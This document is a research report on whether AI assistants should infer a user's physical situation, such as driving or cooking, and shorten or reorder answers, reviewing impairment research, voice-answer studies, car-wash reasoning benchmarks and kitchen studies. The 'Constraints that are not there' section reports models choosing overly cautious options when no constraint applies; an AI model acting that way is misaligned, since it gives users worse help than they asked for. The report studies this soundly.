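# Inferring a User's Physical Situation to Decide How Much to Say

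## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions typed or spoken in everyday language. An assistant usually receives little information about the person asking beyond the words of the question. That person may be sitting at a desk, cooking, walking or driving. This report is about whether an assistant should try to work out what the person is physically doing, and shorten, reorder or delay its answer to suit.

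The facts about wine and cloth are the same for everyone who asks "How do I get a red wine stain out?", but the best length, order and timing of the answer depend on the user's situation. Someone at a desk, with the shirt at home in the laundry basket, can use several paragraphs on how cotton differs from silk, which removers will bleach colours, and why a hot dryer sets the stain. Someone holding the dripping shirt over a sink needs the first step at once (blotting without rubbing, then running cold water through from the back) and the next step only after doing that one. For someone driving home, the best reply is probably a single sentence saying that the stain can wait until they park and the steps can follow then.

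### Situations and situational impairments

A user's *situation* is what the person is physically doing, and where. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Situation Awareness of Conversational Assistants in the Age of LLMs*, chose that word over "context", which dialogue system researchers often use for the earlier conversation. A record that a user dislikes bleach is context in that sense, but it doesn't show whether the user has a free hand. A *cue* is any sign of the situation that reaches the assistant, such as a phrase ("it's in the sink now"), the sound of a tap, the kind of device in use or a sensor reading.

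Wobbrock (2019), in *Situationally-Induced Impairments and Disabilities*, makes finer distinctions, using "situation" for the immediate circumstance, "context" for the activity and its purpose, and "environment" for the wider setting. His example is a welder (context) in a factory (environment) who cannot see a red warning light come on (situation) through a dark mask. These distinctions matter less when deciding how much to say to a driver, because the car, the journey and the light that has just turned green all affect the decision.

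The welder's mask causes a *situational impairment*, a temporary limit on seeing, hearing, speaking or using the hands that comes from an activity or the surroundings. In *Addressing the challenges of situationally-induced impairments and disabilities in mobile interaction*, Tigwell, Gorman and colleagues (2019) contrast trouble hearing a phone call in a noisy crowd with trouble hearing it because of hearing damage.

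The idea developed in accessibility research, and Wobbrock recounts its history. In 1995 Alan Newell described a soldier blinded by smoke, deafened by gunfire and clumsy in a chemical warfare suit, whose abilities on the battlefield would count as severe disability in an ordinary setting. Two years later Gregg Vanderheiden argued that a system people can use while walking, driving or sitting in a meeting will be accessible to almost anyone with a physical or sensory disability. Andrew Sears and Mark Young named the idea "situationally-induced impairments and disabilities" in 2003. They took from the World Health Organization a distinction between an impairment, which is a loss of function, and a disability, which is difficulty in carrying out a task. For example, when cold stiffens someone's fingers, the stiffness is an impairment, and being unable to type on a phone as a result is a disability.

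Wobbrock himself raises the objection that calling such an inconvenience a disability may belittle the experience of disabled people, since a person with an armful of shopping faces none of the stigma or exclusion that they do. He accepts that the two are very different. He keeps the term partly because a phone that works well in one hand may serve both the shopper and a person with one arm, and partly because temporary disabilities can also be fatal, as when people text while driving.

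Wobbrock's list of causes includes gloves, glare, crowds, haste, fear, intoxication and a dead battery. *Human I/O* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts them more simply, by which of four channels (eyes, ears, voice or hands) a situation blocks. Brushing one's teeth interferes with talking to a voice assistant, and a hairdryer drowns out a notification. Washing a dog occupies the hands completely and the eyes partly, but the person can still listen and talk. Liu and colleagues concede that the scheme handles distraction, stress and fatigue poorly, because these have no clear connection with any one channel. For example, a driver's ears are free, but the driver may still be unable to take in six steps for treating a shirt.

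### Why two tasks compete

That limit is on *cognitive load*, the amount of a person's limited attention and working memory (the few things they can keep in mind at once) that a task takes up. A person whose load is below capacity has some attention left for surprises, but once the load exceeds capacity, performance on at least one task breaks down. For a person on the move, the assistant's answer is generally less important than the movement itself.

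Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, argues that attention draws on several partly separate resources and that two tasks interfere more when they need the same ones. An older theory treated attention as a single pool of effort. Wickens separates perceiving and thinking from acting, verbal material from spatial, and hearing from seeing. Within seeing, he separates the sharp central vision needed for reading from the wide-field vision that helps keep a car in its lane. The theory explains why a driver can listen to instructions more easily than read them. Listening can still interfere with driving, because hearing and seeing share some perceptual resources.

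Wickens turns this into a score from 0 to 8. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each of the four distinctions on which both tasks need the same resource. On a rough scoring, listening to the wine-stain steps while driving on an easy road comes to 3, with one point for the driving, one for the listening and one because both involve perceiving and thinking. Reading the steps off a phone instead comes to 5, with one more point because both tasks need the eyes and another because both need sharp central vision. A difficult road adds one to either total.

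In a driving-simulator study, a version of this formula accounted for 98% of the variation in how well drivers responded to hazards across nine conditions. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers prioritized steering over other tasks. Wickens adds that such scores can be used only to rank arrangements against each other, not to show that any of them is acceptable.

Another limit seems to apply whatever the medium. *Dual-task interference in simple tasks* (1994) reports experiments that point to a persistent bottleneck in choosing actions, and probably in retrieving memories, even when both tasks are easy. If so, a person deciding whether to brake could not at the same moment recall whether the soap goes on before the water.

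### Speech and text

A reader can skim a written answer, skip to the fourth step, look away and find the place again. A listener hears the steps in a fixed order, so they have to sit through the first three to reach the fourth, and ask for any step they missed. Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist (2026), in *Souffleur*, a study of a phone display for voice conversations, point out that the listener must hold earlier points in working memory, which the task at hand needs too.

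Wolter and colleagues tried commercial voice assistants on their own commutes and found that long spoken answers overloaded them, so they limited their prototype to one sentence of under 25 words when it answered a direct question. This finding comes from the experience of a few people, mostly the designers. Their formal experiment cannot show whether long answers overload commuters, because it compared two screen displays, each with a separate group, and its 48 participants did nothing else while talking to the assistant.

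*Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison of text and speech. GPT-4 answered 80 questions that people might ask aloud, and raters judged the answers either as text or as recordings, on a scale from 0 to 2. Scores for relevance, helpfulness and correctness were practically the same in both forms. Scores were lower in speech than in text for length (1.44 against 1.70), amount of information (1.59 against 1.72) and ease of understanding (1.77 against 1.84). When raters marked a spoken answer down on length or information, it was nearly always because it was too long or contained too much information. The drop in understanding is small, but these raters only had to judge recordings, without also doing a chore or driving.

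Speech leaves the eyes and hands free, but it is also the medium in which a long answer is hardest to use. This problem predates today's assistants. In *The Influence of User Tailoring and Cognitive Load on User Performance* (Winterboer, Hu and colleagues, 2007), drivers in a simulator struggled with an automated flight-booking service whose first replies were too long.

### What reaches the model

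Today's assistants run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and have been trained further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. The model works only from what the product passes to it, which commonly begins with a *system message*, text that the product supplies before the user's first words. Cho and colleagues wrote one for a voice assistant that calls for simple sentences, no bulleted lists, and only the first three to five steps of a long procedure, followed by a question about whether the user is ready for more. The sample code in OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* has a much barer one: "You are a helpful voice assistant." From either message, the model can infer that the user is probably listening, but not whether they are washing dishes or driving.

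Voice modes differ in how much the language model receives beyond the user's words. In what OpenAI calls a chained pipeline, one component transcribes the user's speech, a language model works on the transcript, and another component reads the reply aloud. The language model generally doesn't receive the sound of a running tap, engine noise or a catch in the speaker's breath unless the transcriber notes it. The alternative is a single model that takes in audio and answers in speech. OpenAI calls such models natively multimodal, meaning that they handle both audio and text as input and output. According to The Next Web (2026), companies with voice agents in service had mostly built them from separate parts when OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a single model of this kind, in May 2026. A single model receives the background sounds along with the words, though it may not use them.

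A newer arrangement falls between these. In September 2026, OpenAI gave outside developers access to a ChatGPT model that listens and speaks at the same time (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Users can interrupt it while it talks, which matters for timing. The model can also delegate harder reasoning to a second model, which receives only the information about the user's surroundings that the first model or the developer's software passes on.

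### Format and content

An answer's *content* is the information it conveys, and its *format* is its length, order, pacing and medium. Huang and colleagues propose that the situation should mainly change the format, not the content. The system would first work out its response, then decide separately how to deliver it. For a user walking outdoors, it would use shorter sentences and a louder voice, and expect a spoken reply. This differs from personalisation, in which two people who ask the same thing get different results.

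The split is attractive mainly because developers can keep improving what assistants know with their existing data and methods, while researchers who study sensors and surroundings build on the result. It is still a proposal, because Huang and colleagues' experiment with people walking round a building tested how users prefer to send messages and did not alter the answers.

An answer a quarter as long must leave out some of the original. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the format sometimes changes the content, but they expect the core message to survive with some paraphrasing. It often will, but not always. For example, a full answer on wine stains might suggest white vinegar and warn against combining it with chlorine bleach, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A short version that keeps the vinegar and drops the warning endangers anyone who has already tried bleach.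 The warning is *critical content*, which an answer must keep at any length because leaving it out could lead to harm.

Some evaluators already make this kind of exception. The scoring rules of *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, favour replies of two to four sentences and summaries instead of long lists, but they never penalise essential details such as confirmation codes, however long these are. It takes more judgement to identify the sentence in a paragraph of advice that would prevent an injury than to recognise a confirmation code.

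In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four assistants the same account, typed or spoken, of a quarrel that ended in a fall down the stairs and a bump on the head. They collected 30 replies from each assistant in each form. British clinical guidance supports advising medical attention in such a case, and every typed exchange produced that advice. In the voice products, it appeared in 25 of 30 replies from Claude, 25 from Gemini, 21 from GPT and 10 from Grok. Most of the spoken replies were also far shorter. The median fell from 217 words to 76 for Claude, from 404 to 44 for Gemini and from 388 to 42 for Grok.

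Length cannot fully explain why spoken replies leave out the advice. GPT's spoken replies were about as long as its written ones and still omitted it nearly a third of the time. A Gemini model that Lee and colleagues queried directly, rather than through the consumer app, averaged about 45 words and included the advice in all 30 replies. That was a different version of Gemini, and the whole study used one story, so the exact figures should not be given much weight, but the 45-word replies do show that a short reply can include the advice. Still, for every assistant's voice product, the replies that included the advice were longer than those that omitted it, so shortening replies without care is risky.

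Order and timing raise the same problem, though less obviously. If a driver hears only one sentence before the traffic moves, that sentence is the whole answer they received, even if the assistant had more to say. If the assistant waits until the car is parked to reply, the driver has no answer until then.

Whether an assistant should adapt therefore depends on whether it can tell what the user is doing from the cues it receives, whether a changed answer helps a person in that situation, and how much harm a wrong guess does. Much of the evidence on whether changed answers help comes from driving simulators and voice systems that predate large language models. A wrong guess can be a *false alarm*, in which the assistant treats someone at a desk as though they were driving and gives them one sentence when they wanted a page, or a *miss*, in which it reads the page aloud to a driver.

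## How an assistant can tell what the user is doing

A driver who asks about a wine stain may mention driving, or may have opened the assistant from the car's own screen. The microphone may pick up engine noise, and a camera in smart glasses may show a steering wheel. If none of this reaches the assistant, it has only the wording of the question and the time it was asked.

What the user says outright is usually the best evidence. The device in use comes next, followed by background sound, then camera and motion sensor data. Guesses from wording or timing are much weaker evidence. This order is rough. For instance, a camera can reveal far more than a microphone, but few users wear one, and software still has to interpret the picture.

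### Statements and devices

A plain statement such as "I'm driving" is about the best evidence an assistant can get, as long as it is still true. The user may have parked by the fourth question without saying so. Such statements can also be ambiguous. "I'm in the car" could come from a driver or a passenger.

The device is a steadier cue, but it reveals less about what the user is doing than about which answers the equipment can deliver. A smart speaker without a screen rules out a written answer and a watch rules out a long one, but neither shows whether the owner is busy. Cars look like the most informative case, and in 2026 several major chatbots became available in them through CarPlay, Apple's system for running iPhone apps on a car's screen. MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT to CarPlay for Hands-Free Voice Conversations* (2026) covered ChatGPT's CarPlay launch in the spring. In September,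 Claude became the fifth major chatbot on CarPlay by 9to5Mac's count, after ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Meta AI. Microsoft offers Copilot there too. Google had no CarPlay app for Gemini at that point, according to Notebookcheck, but had been rolling Gemini out on its own car system, Android Auto, since April.

Apple's developer guide, quoted in iDrop News' *iOS 26.4 Opens CarPlay to ChatGPT and Gemini*, requires assistant apps in CarPlay to work mainly by voice from the moment they open. In a question on Apple's forum, *Clarification and disambiguation in voice-only mode*, a developer cites a further rule against showing text or images in reply to a query. An assistant in CarPlay can therefore assume the user has no written version of its answer.

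An assistant can count on little information about what the user is doing. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay* describes a setting that starts voice mode automatically in CarPlay, so the app can evidently detect that it is connected to a car. But ChatGPT cannot access maps, vehicle information or live location there. Even if the app passes the connection on to the model, that doesn't show whether the car is on a motorway or in a driveway, or whether the user is the driver or a passenger. If someone props the phone on the dashboard and talks to the ordinary app, there is no CarPlay connection to detect.

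It is mostly unknown whether the companies do pass it on, because they rarely publish their system messages. The programmer Simon Willison noted in spring 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system messages for its chat products. Tesla states that conversations with Grok in its cars have no link to the user or the vehicle, but this is a privacy promise and doesn't show whether Grok's instructions mention a car.

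An extracted system message for Gemini in Waymo's driverless taxis, which appeared online under the title *waymo gemini*, describes the assistant as part of "a Waymo autonomous vehicle". It calls for simple language that suits audio-only output and, in most cases, replies of one to three sentences. Nobody in a Waymo is driving, so the limit is there to make replies easy to follow by ear and unobtrusive. In a car with a human driver, short replies would also reduce distraction.

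Gemini also gives shorter answers on Android Auto than on a phone, according to PhoneArena's *Gemini finally comes to Android Auto, bringing smarter AI to your car*. A 9to5Google writer who used it on the road still put shorter replies near the top of the fixes it needed.

### Sound

Loudness is direct evidence only of whether the user can hear. Other sounds need interpreting. A running tap suggests that the user is in a kitchen or bathroom, but someone else may be using it, and a siren may come from the television.

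Models that take in sound have also been poor at using it. *EGOILLUSION* (2025), a test of how well models understand first-person video, added an unrelated background sound to copies of 200 clips and gave a model credit only if it answered correctly on both versions. Scores fell by 32% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28% for MiniCPM, a smaller open model. They fell less when the researchers tested the models' use of the picture by replacing the main object named in the question with a random one. The researchers concluded that the models relied on associations common in language instead of on what they heard. Both models are old, and the audio models in current voice products may well do better.

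Background speech can help a model infer what the user wants to do. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) tested whether models can work out the goal of someone wearing smart glasses. In some cases, Qwen2.5-VL-72B guessed an irrelevant goal from the video alone but a very relevant one when it also received a transcript of the audio, so the useful part of the audio was what people had said.

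### Human I/O

Human I/O, a system by Liu and colleagues, is the most complete attempt to get from raw sensing to a judgement about the user. It sorts situations by whether they block the eyes, ears, voice or hands. Before building it, the team asked ten participants to list situations that make one of these channels unavailable. Of the 82 situations they listed, more than half involved an activity such as driving or cooking, about a third involved a place such as a library, and about a quarter could be sensed directly, such as wearing headphones or holding something. Some situations fell into more than one category.

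The participants also objected to a simple yes or no for whether a channel is available, since someone holding a remote control can put it down. Liu and colleagues therefore defined four levels by how much effort it takes to free the channel: *available*, *slightly affected* (holding a remote control), *affected* (carrying a bag of groceries in each hand) and *unavailable* (hearing at a loud concert).

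The system works in three stages:

1. A webcam and microphone record what the user sees and hears.
2. Once a second, software turns the recording into text. An image-captioning model describes the frame, but it tends to describe the scene and leave out the person, as in "a view of the inside of a passenger bus". A small GPT-3 model rewrites this as "User is riding on a bus" and names the likely place. Other tools look for hands and anything in them, measure loudness and brightness, and sort sounds into 521 types.
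3. GPT-4 receives these lines of text, the definitions of the four levels and three worked examples. It reasons step by step and assigns a level to each channel. To prevent flicker, the system reports a level only when more than three of its last five predictions agree, and otherwise reports "Unsure".

Liu and colleagues tested Human I/O on 300 clips from 60 first-person videos of daily life, covering 32 kinds of scene. Two researchers labelled the level of availability of the person's eyes, hands, hearing and voice in each clip. Human I/O matched the label 82% of the time, and 96% of its predictions were within one level. It did best on voice (92%) and hearing (87%), and worse on eyes (76%) and hands (73%). A system that always answered "available" would have matched 41% of the labels.

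Much of the error came from the middle stage. One kitchen video showed a person washing their hands, and another showed a person stirring a pan. The system described both as preparing food and rated both pairs of hands unavailable, although someone stirring can let go of the spoon for a moment. GPT-4 received only the description, so it could not tell the two activities apart. A model that processes the video directly would avoid this problem. Activities that are not clearly defined, such as walking around a bathroom, also caused trouble. Liu and colleagues add that the camera and microphone may not reveal that someone is brushing their teeth, wearing headphones or has wet fingertips.

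The full version was also slow, taking about 20 seconds per prediction. Liu and colleagues point out that a person's availability usually lasted more than a minute in the videos, so a late prediction would often still be right. That is reasonable for washing up but less so for driving, where a driver can pass through a junction within 20 seconds. A lighter version took about two seconds, but its accuracy fell to 65% overall and 47% for hands.

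Ten people then tried the lighter version in a laboratory. They acted out typing, washing their hands, drying their hair and eating crisps while a call, message or video arrived on a tablet. With the system on, it showed a call during hand-washing on their glasses and let them answer by voice, and it added captions to a video during hair-drying. With it off, they had to stop what they were doing and deal with the tablet. All ten preferred having it on, and they reported less effort, frustration and mental demand.

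This is good evidence that people like well-chosen adaptations in staged scenes. It is weaker evidence about detection, and no evidence about the length of answers, which the system did not change. One participant was happy to tap a screen with wet hands, while another said there was "practically no way" to do it, so even perfect detection of the scene would not show which a given user prefers.

### Systems since Human I/O

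Newer work has mostly focused on tracking the user's task. *Proactive Conversational Assistant for a Procedural Manual Task* (2026) describes an assistant that follows the work from sound and motion sensors alone, runs entirely on the user's device and volunteers step-by-step guidance instead of waiting for questions. The paper leaves out the camera on the grounds that people find head-mounted devices uncomfortable over long periods. Such an assistant can tell fairly well which step the user has reached, and so when to give the next one. But it relies on the user following a particular procedure, which a general chatbot usually cannot assume.

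Smart glasses could supply better evidence about attention than a webcam does. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, an August 2026 survey, notes that current research glasses record eye gaze, head movement, sound and position alongside the video, yet the leading models use the video and ignore most of the rest. The survey calls this a missed opportunity, because head movement that blurs a frame also indicates where the wearer is looking. Liu and colleagues had already suggested tracking gaze and using changes in pupil size to estimate cognitive load. That would help an assistant recognize when a driver can hear it but has no attention to spare, which it would miss by checking only whether the driver's ears are free.

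### When only the words carry the constraint

Most chatbot conversations include no camera or motion sensor data, so when the user's situation matters, the model has to infer it from the text. A question that spread across social media in February 2026 tests a simple version of this skill. The user wants their car washed and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the person who posted the question had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

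In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026, first posted in March and since revised) studied how models arrive at that answer. They measured the probabilities that seven models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families, gave to "walk" and "drive" when the car wash was 100 metres away. Their score is the log probability of "walk" minus that of "drive", so a positive score means the model gave "walk" the higher probability.

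Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the car wash question. Their average scores ran from 2.2, which makes "walk" about nine times as likely as "drive", to 13.8, about a million times as likely. These six got 9 of 108 prompts right across the car wash question and two similar ones, about filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of its 18 right.

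The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that accounted for the need for the car should choose driving to the car wash at every distance, and its score should not change with distance. None of the seven models behaved like this. Each model's scores for the car wash fell with distance in much the same curve as its scores for coffee, only lower. Qwen3-32B, for example, favoured walking up to 3 kilometres for the coffee shop and up to 1 kilometre for the car wash. The goal of washing the car shifted the scores towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which was too small to change the answer at short distances.

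GPT-OSS-120B followed the same pattern. It only weakly favoured walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so the same kind of push was enough to make it choose correctly.

A second experiment replaced either the distance or the goal in the question to see which affected the answer more. In the six models that failed, changing the distance had the larger effect, but the size of the difference depended on the replacement wording. The ratio of the distance effect to the goal effect ranged from about 9 to 38 with contradictory wording ("100km away", or "buy a coffee" as the goal) and from about 1 to 19 with vaguer wording. Li and colleagues therefore treat the finding that distance outweighs the goal as a rough ranking and base their argument on the curves.

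### Constraints that are not there

A model such as GPT-OSS-120B may get such questions right only because it leans towards the cautious option. To check, Li and colleagues used a *paired test*, which puts the same question in two situations to see whether the answer changes as it should. In one of their 100 pairs, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes carrying the item on foot sensible. They tested ten models on these pairs, accessing the hosted ones in July 2026, and had people judge the same questions. *Selectivity* is the share of cautious choices when the constraint applies minus the share when it doesn't, so a model that always picks the cautious option scores zero.

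| | Cautious choice when the constraint applies | Cautious choice when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The strongest models rarely missed a constraint. They more often applied one that wasn't there, a mistake that a test made up only of questions like the original car wash would never have caught. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

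The hardest questions were still those where something, such as a car, has to be present. GPT-5.4 answered these correctly in 47% of its attempts. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted, the ten models said "drive" 46% of the time on average. However, two of the ten made almost no mistakes of any kind.

Stating the fact explicitly helped the models that tended to miss it. Compared with an irrelevant clause of similar length, a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's rate of correct choices by 16 percentage points. Models that seldom missed constraints gained at most 7 points. This supports ranking the user's own statements first, particularly for weaker models.

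*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tested twelve somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The car wash is only its opening example. Its 1,145 questions ask for help with plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that could be used in a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 spotted the problem and declined to go along with the plan in 55% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 46%, while eight of the twelve models each did so in fewer than 30%. The models did worse on questions that contained more numbers.

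The rates are high partly because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had already gotten wrong. In some of the wrong answers, a model had noticed the flaw and helped anyway. When the researchers asked four of the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases, so they had the knowledge but did not apply it. Stronger models have come out since July, and neither set of scores should be taken as a measure of what they can do.

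### From a missing car to a busy listener

These studies show that an unstated physical fact can have too little influence on a model's answer, even when the model could state that fact if asked. They do not show whether a model can tell that its user is busy. Anyone who wants a car washed at a car wash has to get the car there, so a model can infer that requirement from the goal. But it cannot tell from the question "How long do I boil an egg?" alone whether the person is standing at the stove or writing a shopping list.

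Wording sometimes narrows down what the user is doing. "It's in the sink now" suggests that someone is in the middle of the job. Timing can also help. A user who asks "what next?" a minute after each step is probably following along. But a slow reply could mean wet hands, a red light or a ringing doorbell, and a short question may only mean that the user dislikes typing. These cues can at best show what the user is probably doing, whereas the car-wash studies mark answers against a single correct choice.

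*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of inferring what a user has left unsaid, though it covers what the user wants to know rather than what they are doing. It describes an assistant for a simulated town of five characters. A user who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may really want to know whether she is free to talk. Before the assistant answers, a language model estimates the gap between the literal question and the likely need on a scale from 0 to 1, and a larger gap allows more lookups of hidden facts. For the Lin Wei question, a gap of 0.6 allowed three lookups, and the assistant stopped after two, when it found that she was busy.

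On 100 such questions, AURA scored 0.80 out of 1 for meeting the unstated need. A similar assistant without the guessing step scored 0.73, and one that answered only from the visible scene scored 0.22. The gain was largest on questions about whether someone was available. A version that used the estimate only to limit the number of lookups scored 0.83, so most of the machinery was unnecessary. The size of the estimated gap did not predict how much the lookups would help.

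When AURA suspected that a hidden fact mattered, it could look the fact up. A chatbot that suspects its user is cooking usually has no record to check. Guessing also had drawbacks that would matter to a busy listener. In a 25-question pilot, answers took about 14 seconds with the guessing step and about 2 seconds without it. People who compared the two assistants' answers rated AURA's lower for factual accuracy, and AURA's answers were nearly twice as long.

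## Answers for busy hands, walking users and small screens

Correctly guessing a user's situation helps only if it leads to a better answer. For someone at a sink with wet hands, the assistant has to choose how much to say at once, what to say first and when to wait. Researchers have studied these choices mostly by watching people cook, often with voice assistants that predate large language models or with a hidden person supplying the replies.

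### How short a spoken reply can be

In *Keep it Short*, Haas, Rietzler and colleagues (2022) compared short and full spoken replies. They first made common requests to Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant, which nearly always answered in full sentences. They then built a browser-based assistant that could reply in three styles and recruited 72 voice assistant users online, excluding one for inconsistent answers. Each participant made eight requests in their own words and heard all three styles of reply to each, in random order.

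Four requests were questions about tomorrow's weather, the day's appointments, the news and the population of the United States. The other four were commands to set a timer, play a song, set a reminder and change the web page's background colour, which stood in for switching on a light. The shortest style gave only the bare answer to a question ("328 million") and responded to a command by saying "Okay" or just carrying it out. The keyword style also named the request, as in "US population: 328 million" or "Timer, 10 minutes". The third style used full sentences like those of the commercial assistants. The median reply lasted 1.13 seconds in the shortest style, 2.38 seconds in keywords and 4.03 seconds in full sentences.

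Afterwards the participants chose their favourite style for each request:

| Request | Shortest | Keywords | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| Appointments | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| News | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| Population | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Timer | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Music | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| Reminder | 10% | 46% | 44% |
| Background colour | 44% | 35% | 21% |

Keywords were the most popular reply for five of the eight requests, though for weather and reminders they led full sentences by only one or two people. For commands, preferences depended largely on whether participants could check the result themselves. They could see the background change colour, so many were happy with no spoken reply. But "Okay" doesn't confirm that the assistant heard the right time for a reminder, and only 10% preferred it for that request. For both timers and reminders, participants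 rated "Okay" the least useful reply and full sentences the most useful, with keywords in between.

Short replies were at less of a disadvantage for questions. Participants rated all three styles about equally useful for the weather, appointments and population questions, and found both short weather replies easier to understand than the full sentence. However, they found full sentences more natural and likeable for appointments, timers, reminders and the background colour, so the paper's summary that short replies seemed "similarly useful and likable" is a little generous.

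Participants in the experiment by Haas and colleagues did nothing else while listening, and the understanding scores were their opinions, not tests of what they remembered. The longest replies were only a sentence or two, whereas the voice assistants that Lee and colleagues tested usually spoke for much longer. Gemini's replies to the same story ranged from 13 to 423 words. The Haas experiment gives good reason to cut the padding around a short fact while keeping the word or two that shows the assistant heard correctly, but it doesn't show how many steps of a procedure to read out at once.

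### Asking for help on foot

Haas and colleagues also suggest that an assistant could give short answers to short requests, but an experiment with people on the move gives a reason to doubt this.

In their Patrol Study, Huang and colleagues had participants walk round a three-storey university building for 15 minutes, finding listed rooms and counting the people inside. While walking, they researched a topic, such as how to start a baking business, by messaging a human helper on WhatsApp. Each person typed in one session, sent voice messages in another and had no helper in a third. The study recruited 16 people, but its main tables cover only 12.

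Participants preferred speaking, with an average of 3.86 on a scale from 1 (voice much worse than text) to 5 (much better). Their satisfaction with the two sessions was almost the same, at 4.17 for voice and 4.08 for text. Several said it was hard to type while walking, and one said voice might be awkward in public. Participants also used longer sentences when speaking, averaging 10.7 words against 7.4 in text. An assistant that matched the length of the request would therefore tend to give longer replies to walking users who speak than to those who type.

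The Patrol Study cannot show how long replies to people on foot should be, because the helper always replied in text, usually with one short line about what they were looking up. The helper put the findings themselves in a shared document for the participant to open on the phone.

### One action at a time

The most detailed evidence on busy hands comes from home kitchens. In *Rewriting the Script*, Hwang, Oza and colleagues (2023) watched twelve people cook a recipe of their choice at home with Alexa, nearly always on a speaker without a screen. Alexa mostly read the steps aloud as written. Every cook asked to hear at least one step again, with an average of four such requests per session for recipes of about eight steps.

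The steps that cooks asked to hear again averaged ten more words than the others, and about one more action and one more ingredient. One of these steps listed seven ingredients and two bowls and involved three actions. When one cook was given a printed copy of her recipe afterwards, she split a single step for breading pork chops into six.

Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend one main action per step, with any others small or closely related to it. They reasonably call this a preliminary rule of thumb, since nobody in the study heard the same recipe with both long and short steps. Some cooks also complained that the steps were split too finely. One heard the garnishes for her dish in three steps and had to keep moving back and forth between them, though she thought of garnishing as one job. A good step seems to be whatever the person will do in one go, which may take more than one sentence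 to describe.

A much larger study gives the same advice. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 conversations in which Alexa users in the United States asked an assistant called TWIZ for help with cooking or DIY. "Next step" was the most common spoken request, and users spoke an average of 2.8 words at a time. Participants in laboratory studies and people paid to act out such conversations say far more, with an average of 12.8 words in one well-known set of acted conversations.

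TWIZ split long instructions into short steps for everyone, so these conversations can't be used to measure the effect of splitting. Most of them also came from people who had a finger free to tap, since 91% of the conversations took place on devices with screens and users tapped the screen for about two-thirds of their turns.

How much detail a step needs depends on the person. *Towards a Proactive Cooking Companion for the Elderly* (Esteve, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot in which a beginner liked hearing why to save the pasta water, while an experienced cook who follows recipes closely preferred concise steps. An assistant built on a large language model can easily give such explanations, but it can also give too many. In *Mango Mango, How to Let The Lettuce Dry Without A Spinner?* (Chan, Li and colleagues, 2024), twelve people made a salad with help from a voice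 assistant that ran on GPT-3.5. They valued its advice beyond the recipe but complained of information overload.

### Putting information where the cook needs it

Written recipes usually list the quantities at the top and leave them out of the steps. This works on paper, where a cook can glance up the page. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, one cook heard at the sixth step that she should melt the butter and add the garlic and ginger, and she had to ask for the amounts. Seven of the eleven cooks whose sessions the researchers could analyse asked for a quantity.

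The remedy is to repeat the amount beside the action that uses it, as in "add three tablespoons of butter". That makes the step slightly longer, but the cook doesn't have to ask for the amount, a question this version of Alexa often answered badly. When one cook asked how much vinegar she needed, Alexa gave her medical advice on drinking vinegar before meals.

Some information has to come before the step it belongs to. One cook waited about an hour for her cakes to cool before asking for the next step, which was to make the buttercream while the cakes cooled. Another used all her onions at once because she did not know a later step needed some. Two cooks who knew they would have to preheat the oven kept asking for the next step until they reached the step that gave the temperature.

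Five of the eleven cooks missed the last step because they did not know there was one, though this did little harm in these recipes. Hwang and colleagues suggest a short overview at the start and markers such as "step 2 of 12". These add a few words, but they let listeners know how long the instructions are, which readers can see from the length of the page.

Cutting words without regard to their meaning also caused problems. Alexa skipped text in brackets and some preparation notes, so it read "5 eggs, boiled" as "5 eggs", though the word "boiled" appeared nowhere else in the recipe. It also left out an author's note about storing the chicken and sauce separately. The cook who needed that note had already poured the sauce over everything, so she couldn't save the leftovers as planned.

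### Waiting, repeating and moving on

An assistant that gives one step at a time needs to know when to give the next. In the Wizard of Oz study *Exploring the Role of Conversational Cues in Guided Task Support* (Vtyurina and Fourney, 2018), ten people made a spice rub for corn with a simulated assistant. A person in another room listened and chose each reply from a prepared list. The assistant named one ingredient or gave one instruction, then waited.

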